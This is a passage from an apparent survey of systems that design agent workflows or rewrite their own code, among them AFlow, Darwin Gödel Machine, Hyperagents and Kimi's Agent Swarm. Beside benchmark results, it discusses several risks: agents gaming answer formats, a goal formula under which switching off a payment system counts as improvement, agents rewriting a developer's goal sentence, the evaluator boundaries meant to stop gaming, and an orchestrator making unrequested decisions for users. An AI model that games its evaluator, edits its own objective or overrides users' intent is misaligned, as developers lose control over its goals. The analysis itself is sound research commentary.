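A workflow in AFlow consists of nodes and edges. Each node is one call to a language model, and its settings are the model, the prompt, the temperature (how random the output is) and the output format. The edges are code that determines which node runs next and what it receives, and they can include loops and conditions. The researchers fixed the model, temperature and format, so the designer agent wrote only the prompts and edges.

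They also supplied operators, which are ready-made groups of nodes for common jobs. Ensemble picks the best of several answers, Review and Revise criticises an answer and corrects it, Test runs a program against test cases, and Programmer writes Python code and executes it. Custom is a plain node for which the designer writes the prompt. The task is then to find

*W*\* = arg max *G*(*W*, *T*), over all workflows *W* in *S*

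where *S* contains every combination of prompts, edges and operators, *T* is the task, and *G* is the evaluator. Nothing else in the formula ranks one workflow above another.

AFlow looks for *W*\* with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method for exploring a tree of possibilities without trying all of them. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow, and each branch is one edit.

Before the search, a program sets aside a fifth of the problems for validation and runs a blank workflow on them five times. It keeps the problems whose scores varied most across the runs. The researchers wrote this rule, but no person picked the problems, and running the blank workflow with a different model would have produced a different set.

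Each round then has four stages. In selection, the program draws one workflow at random from a shortlist of the top three and the blank one. In expansion, the designer agent reads that workflow, the edits already tried on it with their results, and logs of its wrong answers, then makes one change. In evaluation, the new workflow runs five times on the validation problems, and its average becomes its score. In backpropagation, the program adds the edit, the new score and whether it beat the parent workflow's score to the parent's record. The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the top three have not improved for five rounds.

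The chance of selecting workflow *i* from a shortlist of *n* is

*P*(*i*) = λ/*n* + (1 − λ) · exp(α(*s*ᵢ − *s*_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(*s*ⱼ − *s*_max))

Here *s*ᵢ is the workflow's score and *s*_max is the best score on the list. The first term gives every workflow the same small chance, and the second favours high scores. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and α to 0.4, although an appendix swaps these values.

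### One round with numbers

Zhang and colleagues published the tree from a search on MATH, a set of difficult maths problems. The best workflows before round 10 came from rounds 5 (55.1%), 9 (53.8%) and 3 (52.8%). The blank workflow from round 1 scored 48.7%.

With the scores as percentages, the exponentials for these four are 1, 0.584, 0.390 and 0.078, which add up to 2.052. The chance of selecting workflow 5 is therefore 0.2/4 + 0.8 × 1/2.052 = 0.05 + 0.39 = 0.44. The tree records scores as fractions, however (0.551 instead of 55.1), and the paper does not specify which form goes into the formula. The choice makes a large difference:

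| Workflow | Score | Chance with percentages | Chance with fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 5 | 55.1% | 44% | 25.2% |
| Round 9 | 53.8% | 28% | 25.1% |
| Round 3 | 52.8% | 20% | 25.0% |
| Round 1 (blank) | 48.7% | 8% | 24.7% |

When scores are written as fractions, they determine which workflows reach the shortlist but have almost no influence after that. The choice of unit therefore affects what the system pursues, because it sets how strongly the evaluator guides the search.

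In the actual run, the program selected workflow 3. The designer added a node that writes a step-by-step solution and changed the Ensemble operator so that it compares several approaches. The new workflow scored 50.4%, below workflow 3's 52.8%, so the program recorded the edit as a failure. The program selected workflow 3 again in rounds 13 and 14, and the round 14 attempt reached 53.1%. No workflow in the published tree scored higher than workflow 5.

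The designer made workflows 5 and 9 by editing workflow 3, and it described both edits with the same sentence. Its description in round 10 omits the word "detailed" but is otherwise identical. A developer who read only these descriptions would not have guessed that the workflows' scores would range from 50.4% to 55.1%.

AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3 across six benchmarks in maths, programming and question answering, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet designing the workflows and GPT-4o-mini running them. The best hand-written method averaged 76.0, and Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2, which is worse than asking GPT-4o-mini each question once (72.8). AFlow's own team ran Meta Agent Search for this comparison, but the poor result fits what the study of the full archive found. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, one of AFlow's workflows let DeepSeek-V2.5 match GPT-4o at less than a twentieth of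 the cost.

Some of the gains came from learning which answer format the grader marked correct. In round 2 on MATH, the designer wrote a prompt that told the model to put its final answer in a box. Nobody had told the designer how the scoring worked, but it could compare right and wrong answers in the logs. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the best workflow ends with a step that shortens the answer to just a name or phrase.

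### Handing over more of the work

People wrote AFlow's operators and may have to write new ones for each new kind of task. In *A²Flow*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a model write them instead. The model turns each worked example of a task into small program steps, merges steps that do similar things, and condenses the result further along six separate lines of reasoning. For ALFWorld, a simulation in which an agent does household chores, it produced three operators called Planner, Executor and Validator. The researchers' prompt gives execution and validation as examples of what to look for, so the model had some help.

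A²Flow averaged 81.5 on AFlow's six benchmarks, against 79.6 for AFlow. But Zhao and colleagues list AFlow's HumanEval score as 90.9, while AFlow's own paper reports 94.7. Using the higher score reduces A²Flow's lead to about one point. On MATH, the model's operators alone scored 53.9%, compared with 56.2% for the hand-written ones. They beat the hand-written operators, at 58.5%, only when each step could also read the output of all previous steps.

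People also used to supply the starting workflow, which was blank. *FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts one from logs of past work. A program finds the most common pattern of tool use in the logs, such as one search followed by two parallel look-ups, and a tree search then improves on it. The steps can call real tools, for instance to find hotels. On finance, sports, travel and weather questions, a judge model scored FlowScout's answers 0.74 out of 1 on average and AFlow's 0.62, but FlowScout took about 23 seconds per question instead of 18. In finance, the extracted workflow scored 0.21 before the search and 0.73 after it, while a search that started from nothing reached 0.56.

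People still supplied the reference answers, the prompt templates and the scoring. Half of FlowScout's score depends on whether the workflow makes the same tool calls as the logs, with the same inputs and in the same order. If the log has three calls and the workflow makes four, and two match, the workflow scores 2/4 = 0.5 on this half. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that this can penalise a different but equally valid set of calls. The evaluator therefore includes the procedure somebody once used to do the job, and the search aims partly to reproduce it.

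### Who wrote the seven parts

Both of the main systems leave most of the seven parts to people:

| Part | Meta Agent Search | AFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Stated objective | The researchers: perform well on the named benchmark, with interestingly new agents | The researchers: solve problems of the named type |
| Task data | Benchmark authors; the researchers drew the sample | Benchmark authors; the researchers' rule kept the problems with the most variable scores |
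| Evaluator | Benchmark authors wrote the answers; the researchers chose the measure | The same |
| Workflow | The designer agent, using the researchers' supporting code and starting examples | The designer agent wrote prompts and edges; the researchers wrote the operators and fixed the model settings |
| Rule for making changes | The researchers' prompts; the model judges what is interesting | The researchers: one edit per round, after reading the logs; the model chooses the edit |
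| Rule for choosing what to build on | The researchers show the whole archive; the designer agent picks what to borrow | The researchers' selection formula |
| Stopping rule | The researchers: 25 or 30 rounds | The researchers: 20 rounds, or five without improvement |

In both systems, the designer agent can change only the workflow. It has more freedom in Meta Agent Search because it also decides which earlier designs to use. AFlow selects earlier designs with a formula and a random draw.

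### Does the designer agent choose only the means?

According to the table, the designer agent can't edit the objective, the questions or the scoring. Everything it writes is therefore a means to a goal that somebody else set.

This description is accurate for problems with one right answer. The best ARC workflow includes a subgoal nobody wanted, writing readable programs, but this doesn't change what counts as success, because a readable program that produces the wrong grid still fails.

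Most work has no answer key, however. Zhang and colleagues tried AFlow on two open-ended tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge and a scoring guide they had written. One request was for a novel research idea in environmental anthropology that addresses significant challenges and is feasible with current technology. The best workflow, found in round 6, picks the most promising idea by four criteria. Three (novelty, impact and feasibility) more or less repeat the request. The designer agent added the fourth, "alignment with current research trends".

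A scholar who asks for a novel idea may want one that goes against the trend, and this workflow's fourth criterion could discard that idea before she saw it. The request does mention the current research landscape, which could perhaps imply the criterion. Three human graders gave the workflow's output their highest marks of the whole search, but they judged only the proposals that came out and couldn't tell what the criterion had removed.

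The second task was to write a novel, apparently of exactly 20,000 words, since the model without a workflow gave that length as a reason for declining. The workflow that both GPT-4o and the human graders ranked first included an instruction to aim for about 10,000 words per chapter, and it produced 27,000 words in total. The scoring guide doesn't mention length, so the stated length requirement counted for less than the qualities listed in the guide.

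In the bug-fixing group, the developer's sentence didn't cover customers who want two identical orders. One workflow might have its coders block any repeat order within ten minutes, and another might have them add a message asking whether the customer meant to order twice. Both could pass all forty old bug reports if none came from such a customer. Whichever version the designer agent writes then becomes the shop's policy, even if the developer would have cared which. A workflow can also lose safe behaviour in this way if nobody scores it.

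A human contractor who was unsure about such a choice could ask the owner. Neither Meta Agent Search nor AFlow has a step for the designer agent to ask questions, so the agent can rely only on the objective, the score and its training.

The claim that the designer chooses only the means is true of benchmarks but only partly true of open-ended work. There, the developer can regain the control over goals that she has lost, because the workflows are code and prompts that she can read. She can look for sentences that describe a good result and check whether she agrees with them. If she finds an instruction to block repeat orders, she can add a test in which a customer wants two identical lamps. A workflow with that instruction will then no longer get the same score as the one without it.

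## Agents that rewrite their own code

The designer agents described so far write other agents but do not change themselves. A program can also rewrite its own code, including the part that makes the changes and possibly the text that states the purpose of those changes.

### A machine that needs a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical computer that may rewrite any of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who found a way for mathematical statements to refer to themselves.

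The machine starts with a program for dealing with the world, which may be a poor one, and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, what its builder knows about the environment, and its goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function *u*, a number to maximise. Typically this is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

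*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env*]

Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of its environment, *r* is the reward at each moment, *T* is the machine's last moment, and E is the expected value. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites until it can prove that

*u*(if the machine runs this rewrite now) > *u*(if it does not)

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

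The right-hand side includes the expected reward from any better rewrite the machine might find later, because a machine that doesn't run this rewrite goes on searching. The proof therefore shows that running this rewrite beats waiting for another one, and Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. A rewrite can still be small. In one of his examples, it is eight in the evening, the fridge is empty and the shops close at half past. Without first working out the best route, the machine can prove that leaving now is better than going hungry.

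The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Any later goal therefore derives from the one the developer first wrote, but she may be unable to change that goal herself. Suppose *u* counts the customers who pay once per order, and the developer later decides that customers should be able to undo any charge within an hour. The machine could adopt her new goal only by proving that it leads to more customers paying once. Her change of mind would have no bearing on that proof unless she had written *u* to include her later wishes.

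The proof also concerns only the formula as written, which may not capture what its author meant. If *u* rewarded days without a recorded double charge, switching off the payment system would be a provable improvement. Schmidhuber mentions a milder case, in which repeating one simple action as fast as possible earns the most reward. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because that software only slows it down.

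Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some real improvements, as well as any it can't prove useful in the time it has. Agents built on language models face a more basic difficulty, because nobody has axioms from which to derive what a model will do when it gets a new tool.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

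In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with test scores. They point out that a tool for running tests may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another, so the only practical way to find out whether it helps is to try it.

In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO generated, modified and tested its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a benchmark for this, so people make their judgments before the run instead of during it.

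The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a foundation model and two tools. One runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them whole. Each of the 80 rounds goes like this:

1. **Choose a parent.** A program draws an agent from the archive. Agents with higher scores have a better chance, and agents that already have many children have a worse one.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, its attempted repair, and the benchmark's tests with their results. It proposes one improvement to the agent's general coding ability and writes it up as a feature request.
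3. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The result is the child.
4. **Score the child.** It first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it goes on to 50 more. On the more expensive benchmark, the best agents then attempt another 140.
5. **Archive it.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

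About half of the children (51.3%) passed that last check. The rest had damaged themselves too badly to continue.

When an agent edits its own code, it is doing a coding task, so the researchers could treat a higher score on coding benchmarks as a sign that the agent was also better at editing itself. They used SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages. In the 2025 results, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and its best descendant solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, the figures were 14.2% and 30.7%. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

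The agents gave themselves an editing tool that can show a few lines or replace one phrase. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have another model pick the best. On SWE-bench, these improvements carried over to a model that the agents hadn't used during the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the final agent scored only about one percentage point higher than the starting agent when both used a different model.

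The diagnosing model sees the benchmark's hidden tests, so it could have the agent memorise answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. The agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, an improvement that memorised answers could hardly explain.

### How much the self-editing contributed

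The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores here cover only the 50 benchmark tasks used in the search, on which the full system reached 38.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-improvement: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
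| No archive: each agent edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy choice: the best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The second and third rows show the test of self-editing. With a fixed designer, as in Meta Agent Search, the system scored 11 points lower on SWE-bench and 10 points lower on Polyglot. Removing the archive lowered the scores much more and eliminated the entire improvement on Polyglot.

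The last row is the most relevant to who steers the system. Its agents edited themselves exactly as in the full version, and only the rule for choosing parents differed. Scores fell by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, nearly as much as when self-editing was removed. The original rule, a few lines of arithmetic that people wrote and no agent could change, apparently mattered about as much as the agents' ability to improve the editor. The researchers report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot (three runs, averaging 40.7%), so the exact differences deserve little weight.

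The archive matters partly because it keeps agents that score worse than their parents. Two such agents, from rounds 4 and 56, were ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both, and the best agent would not have been created.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit its diagnosis step, where people tell it what counts as an improvement. The prompt for that step asks for a plan to improve the agent's coding ability. That wording works for coding benchmarks but fails elsewhere, because an agent that gets better at writing poems, for example, doesn't get better at editing code as a result. In a small separate trial, the researchers had the system try to reduce hallucinations instead.

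Jenny Zhang, who led that work, also led *Hyperagents*, which lets the agents edit this step as well. Each hyperagent has a task part and a designer part, and the designer part can rewrite both. The rest of the loop is much the same, with an archive, a choice of parents and a score for each child.

The designer part receives a single instruction, "Modify any part of the codebase", along with the locations of the code and earlier evaluation results, and the number of rounds remaining. The instruction does not mention a score or any need for improvement. The model can infer that goal from the folder of results, but if it infers wrongly, the rule for choosing parents will still favour the children that score well.

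On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers then ran them on two other tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the robotics task, it writes a reward function, the formula a simulated four-legged robot learns from. The agents practised on getting the robot to walk forward and were finally tested on getting its torso as high as possible. The table gives the median test score of five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

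| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Designer part fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, coding prompt | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt adapted by people | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

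The last two rows show how much the wording of one fixed step can matter. After people adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis prompt to the new tasks, its paper review score rose from zero to 0.590. Hyperagents did not need a person to adapt the prompt. They also scored higher than the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Most of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 came from fixing the format of the answers, not from better judgment of the papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. One later agent accepted 99% of the papers and was right 49% of the time, so correct formatting accounted for roughly 0.5 of the rise and better judgment for the remaining 0.2. A reviewer agent that people had written for an earlier project scored 0.630.

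In robotics, hyperagents nearly always wrote reward functions that made the robot jump, while the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote ones that only made it stand tall. Jumping is better if the score is torso height, but someone who wanted the robot to look over a wall might prefer that it stand still.

### An agent's notes to itself

The designer parts built tools for their own use without being instructed to, such as a record of scores across generations and a memory file. The memory file from one run shows how a program comes to write standards of judgment.

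Generation 55 predicted 63% of the conference decisions correctly but, according to a note in the file, was too harsh, because it accepted only a quarter of the papers. Generation 64 was more balanced and got 61% right. Generation 66 overcorrected, accepting 94% of the papers and getting 52% right. The designer part attributed this to phrases in the prompt such as "critical yet fair". It wrote new criteria for rejection, made rejection the default in borderline cases, and set itself a target of rejecting 55 to 65% of papers.

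No person chose that target or that default. As long as the agent is scored on agreement with past decisions, both are only means to a higher score, and a later generation will drop them if they lower it. But if a conference used this agent to review new papers, there would be no past decisions to check it against, and the default would become the conference's policy, just as a rule about repeat orders could become the shop's policy.

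### Moving the designer to another job

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a designer part that had developed on paper review and robotics would be any use on something else. They chose the grading of solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The designer part no longer edited itself and had 50 rounds to produce a good grader. The researchers then measured how far the best grader's test score exceeded that of the agent it started from:

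| What they moved to the new job | Gain in test score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting agent) | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Only the task part | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Only the designer part | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both parts | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Almost all of the benefit came from the designer part. The same format problem affects these numbers, since the starting agent again scored zero because its answers were unreadable. Experience seems to save time more than it improves the final result. In longer runs of 200 rounds, in which the designer part could again edit itself, experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) and new ones 0.610 (0.510–0.680), which was not a significant difference.

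The experiment comes close to the control test, although the researchers weren't studying who controls the goal. They changed the task from predicting conference decisions to grading proofs, and a designer part that had rewritten itself many times produced agents for the new goal. It evidently carried over methods, such as keeping records, but was not tied to its old task. The test would have detected smaller leftovers, such as a tendency to mark borderline cases down, only if they lowered the score.

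The researchers changed the goal by supplying new tasks and a new way of scoring them, not by editing a sentence that stated the goal. The result is good evidence that whoever supplies the tasks and the scoring method controls a system like this. It gives no reason to expect the same response when a developer changes only the sentence.

### Who gets to have children

The rule for choosing parents is short enough to work through. Let α*ᵢ* be the score of agent *i* and *nᵢ* the number of its children that run. The program first finds the midpoint α_mid, which is the average of the three highest scores in the archive. It then calculates

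*sᵢ* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α*ᵢ* − α_mid)))

*hᵢ* = 1 / (1 + *nᵢ*)

*pᵢ* = *sᵢhᵢ* / Σ*ⱼ* *sⱼhⱼ*

The first line turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an agent at the midpoint. The second reduces the weight of agents that already have children. The third turns the products into probabilities.

Suppose the archive holds three agents that score 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 and have 4, 1 and 0 children. The midpoint is 0.45.

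| Score | Children | *s* | *h* | *s* × *h* | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.622 | 0.2 | 0.124 | 17% |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 33% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.378 | 1 | 0.378 | 50% |

The worst agent is three times as likely to become a parent as the best one. If the rule ignored children, the chances would be about 41% for the best agent, 33% for the middle one and 25% for the worst. When the researchers wrote *hᵢ*, they decided that the search would favor untried agents.

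The Darwin Gödel Machine uses nearly the same rule but fixes the midpoint at 0.5. Once agents score well, the rule barely distinguishes between them. Agents scoring 0.90 and 0.80 would have *s* values of 0.98 and 0.95. With the midpoint at 0.85, the values would be 0.62 and 0.38, which gives the better agent a clear advantage.

### What the agents can and cannot edit

An appendix to *Hyperagents* sets out the editable boundary, which few papers in this field do so plainly:

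| Agents can edit | Agents cannot edit |
|---|---|
| The prompts of both parts | The evaluator |
| Tools, and the code that reads the model's answers | The task data |
| Memory and logs | The foundation model |
| Error handling and the order of steps | The number of rounds and the time limit for each |
| The number and arrangement of model calls | The rule for choosing parents, except in one trial |

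Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the right-hand column: safety, preventing agents from gaming the evaluation, and keeping runs comparable. They would like to move more items to the left-hand column in future work, but they note that every real system has some fixed boundary, at least its hardware and its objective.

Only one trial let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which began as random choice. The average test score across paper review and robotics was 0.491 (0.387–0.512), compared with 0.428 (0.407–0.432) when the choice stayed random and 0.532 (0.384–0.586) with the researchers' handcrafted rule. None of the differences was significant, so the trial can't show that the agents' rules were better than random choice or worse than the researchers' rule.

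What the agents wrote is more informative. In every run, they soon replaced random choice with a version of a standard method that adds a bonus to each agent's score:

bonus = *c* × √(ln(*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1))

Here *N* is the total number of children, *n* is the number of children the agent has, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. Like the handcrafted rule, this favours agents that score well and have few children. Some later versions also gave extra weight to recent or unusual agents, or searched more widely when progress stalled.

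The agents therefore kept using the score, although nothing required them to. An agent could have written a rule that ignored scores and favoured, for instance, the agents with the longest code. The evaluator would still have scored every child, but the scores would no longer have affected which lines of descent continued. Little prevented a bad rule from taking over for a while, because the newest agent in the archive always chose, however poorly it had scored.

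With this, the table of seven parts can be filled in for both systems:

| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Stated objective | The researchers: improve general coding ability | The researchers' first instruction names no aim; the agents can rewrite it |
| Task data | Benchmark authors; the researchers chose the subsets | The same, with past conference decisions for paper review |
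| Evaluator | Benchmark authors wrote the tests; the researchers chose the measure | Conference reviewers, expert graders and benchmark authors supplied the standards; the researchers chose the measures |
| Workflow | The agents, from the researchers' first agent | The agents, from the researchers' first program |
| Rule for making changes | The researchers' diagnosis prompt; o1 picks the change and the agent carries it out with code it can edit | The agents, from the researchers' one-line instruction |
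| Rule for choosing what to build on | The researchers' formula | The researchers' formula; the agents in one trial |
| Stopping rule | The researchers: 80 rounds | The researchers: 50 to 200 rounds, depending on the experiment |

Self-editing makes the greatest difference to the bug-fixing group in the first row. In a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, "stop the double charges" could go into the diagnosis prompt, where the agents could not change it. In a hyperagent, it would most naturally go into the designer part's instruction, which the agents can edit like every other line of the program. An agent might shorten the sentence, or replace it with "make more of the forty tests pass" because that describes the score more exactly. The developer could prevent this by keeping her sentence in a file outside the boundary and having the outer program add it to the prompt in every round. That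 would protect the wording, though the agents could still write code that ignores it.

### Related systems and their boundaries

Several other systems edit themselves within narrower or different limits. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, published by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues in 2025, also solves coding problems and edits its own code. It builds on its best version instead of exploring a whole archive, so Zhang and colleagues modelled their greedy version on it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues class it with the systems whose agents rewrite themselves under a fixed, handcrafted improvement procedure.

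In *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), agents edit their own workflows, tools and prompts, and learn from one another. Each round has two parents and two children, and each child draws on both parents' code changes and failure logs. The researchers wrote the rule for picking parents, which multiplies an agent's score by the square root of its novelty. An agent counts as novel if it solves different tasks from the agents most like it.

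This system reached 71.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that used the same models and about as many agents. But sharing logs makes authorship harder to trace. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, every child has one parent, so a developer who finds a strange instruction can follow a single chain back to the agent that introduced it. When agents share logs, the instruction may have come from a different line of descent.

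*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, has the tightest boundary of these systems. A harness is the scaffold around a model. The model could edit only one file, and only at points the team had marked in advance, such as the instructions for checking a result or recovering from an error. The same model does the tasks and, after a program groups its failures by cause, proposes the edits. Under one retained edit, an agent that reaches 50 tool messages is told that it seems to be stuck and should choose the smallest remaining step.

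Their rule for accepting an edit is the nearest thing here to Schmidhuber's demand for proof. They divide the tasks into a set whose failures the model learns about and a held-out set that it never sees. Let Δ_in and Δ_out be the changes in the number of solved tasks in each. An edit survives only if

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_out) > 0

An edit that solves ten more visible tasks but one fewer held-out task is rejected. Under this rule, all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks improved. The largest gain was GLM-5's rise from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out jobs across several apps.

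The rule is cautious, but it can protect only what the tasks measure, and Zhang and colleagues say that higher-stakes changes would need more than a pass rate. Their held-out tasks are also used both to decide which edits to keep and to score the results, so some of the reported gain may come from edits that scored well by chance. A developer with forty old bug reports could avoid this by keeping ten of them out of the search and testing only the final version on them, once.

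## Workflows written during the task

All the systems described so far test candidate workflows on practice tasks and use scores to decide which to keep. A user with a single request often can't wait for that. A language model can instead write the workflow during the task. As the orchestrator, it reads the request, decides which roles the job needs, writes instructions for an agent in each role, and revises the plan as results arrive.

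The goal comes from the wording of the user's request and from how the orchestrator's training has led it to respond to similar wording. The workflow for that request is not selected by its score on a benchmark.

### An orchestrator that invents the roles

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published a fairly detailed account of how it trained a model to do this. Chenchen Zhang's survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls it the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their coding tools run agents in parallel, but the public material Zhang reviewed doesn't disclose whether they train their models to coordinate those agents.

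In Moonshot's Agent Swarm, described in the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the orchestrator has two special tools. One creates a subagent from a name and a system prompt, the standing instructions that set an agent's role and limits. The other sends a subagent a task. Each subagent works with its own memory, so it receives only as much of the user's request as the orchestrator passes on. It returns a single message when it finishes.

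The roles can be almost anything. The Decoder, a technology news site, mentions a "physics researcher" and a "fact-checker", and Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* shows twenty "writers" continuing the same novel in different literary styles. According to Kimi's announcement, K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents through 1,500 coordinated steps. Its successor, K2.6, raised these limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps.

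Moonshot's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* gives the example of a request for the top three creators in each of 100 niche areas of YouTube. The orchestrator first researches and defines the areas, then creates 100 subagents to search them. The user didn't specify the areas, so the orchestrator set a good part of the goal before creating any subagents. Most users would probably welcome this, but a user who wanted to advertise fishing gear might get 100 areas that don't include fishing.

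### What Moonshot rewarded

Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and behaviour that earns a high reward becomes more likely. The subagents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. A reward for the whole group is a bad guide to what each member should change, because the group can succeed when some members did poor work or fail when most did well. With the subagents fixed, training could change only how the orchestrator delegated.

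The reward had three parts:

*r* = λ₁ · *r*_parallel + λ₂ · *r*_finish + *r*_perf

The first part of the reward encourages the orchestrator to create subagents, because otherwise it tended to do everything itself. That part alone would teach it to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part, *r*_finish, rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The last part, *r*_perf, scores the final result. The weights on the first two parts, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, which leaves only *r*_perf.

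Moonshot also limited the length of a job, measured in critical steps. For each stage *t*, this measure adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (*S*_main(*t*) + maxᵢ *S*_sub,*i*(*t*))

Suppose such an orchestrator runs the bug-fixing group in three stages and takes one step of its own in each. The planner takes 8 steps, the two coders take 20 and 12 in parallel, and the reviewer takes 10. Only the slower coder's steps count toward the total, which is (1 + 8) + (1 + 20) + (1 + 10) = 41.

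If the limit is 35, the orchestrator has to shorten the workflow. It could split the slower coder's work between two coders who take 10 steps each, which brings the total down to 33, or drop the reviewer, which brings it down to 30. Moonshot wanted the first kind of solution, but *r*_perf discourages the second only on tasks where unreviewed work scores worse.

Moonshot's training tasks also encouraged delegation. Moonshot wrote requests that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files, without instructing the model to work in parallel. The orchestrator that Agent Swarm users get therefore has a strong tendency to delegate, which comes from Moonshot's choice of tasks and not from the user's request.

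Running more subagents at once doesn't always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared several models as orchestrators and found that K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

On Moonshot's own tests, the swarm clearly beat a single K2.5 agent:

| Benchmark | One agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
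| WideSearch (collecting many items from many sources) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's in-house test of large jobs | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached the same quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, Moonshot also tested a single agent that cleared its history whenever its memory filled up. It scored 74.9, which makes the swarm's gain look smaller. Much of the swarm's advantage on BrowseComp may have come from giving each subagent a fresh memory. Moonshot's later model Kimi K3, which can hold about four times as much text at once, scored 90.4 without clearing or compressing its history.

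Training also affects how a model handles an unclear request. For tasks without a checkable answer, Moonshot had other models judge the output on criteria the user doesn't see, such as helpfulness, the right level of detail and the look of the finished product. *Kimi K3* (2026), which announced the K3 model, warns that it may "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when the user's intent is ambiguous. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks, and recommends giving the model explicit limits.

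### An agent that makes its own tools

A system can also redesign itself during a task without creating any other agents. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a coding agent that starts with only a command line and writes scripts to use as tools when it needs them. After every step, the agent is reminded in a message to consider whether a new or better tool would help. Xia and colleagues found this reminder necessary.

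In one case, the agent was repairing a library catalogue whose records were in a format called MARC. It wrote a program to display these records as readable text. Hardly anyone would have thought to supply such a tool in advance. The agent also wrote an editing tool that warns when the text to be replaced doesn't exist. The standard command reports success in that situation, so a failed edit can go unnoticed.

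With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 75.4% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a part of SWE-bench that people had checked. The agent it was based on, which couldn't make tools this way, solved 70.6%. The average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68. On a smaller set of 60 problems, Live-SWE-agent solved 39 and the Darwin Gödel Machine 32, although the latter had needed 1,231 hours of searching beforehand. (Xia and colleagues took that figure from earlier work and didn't rerun the system.)

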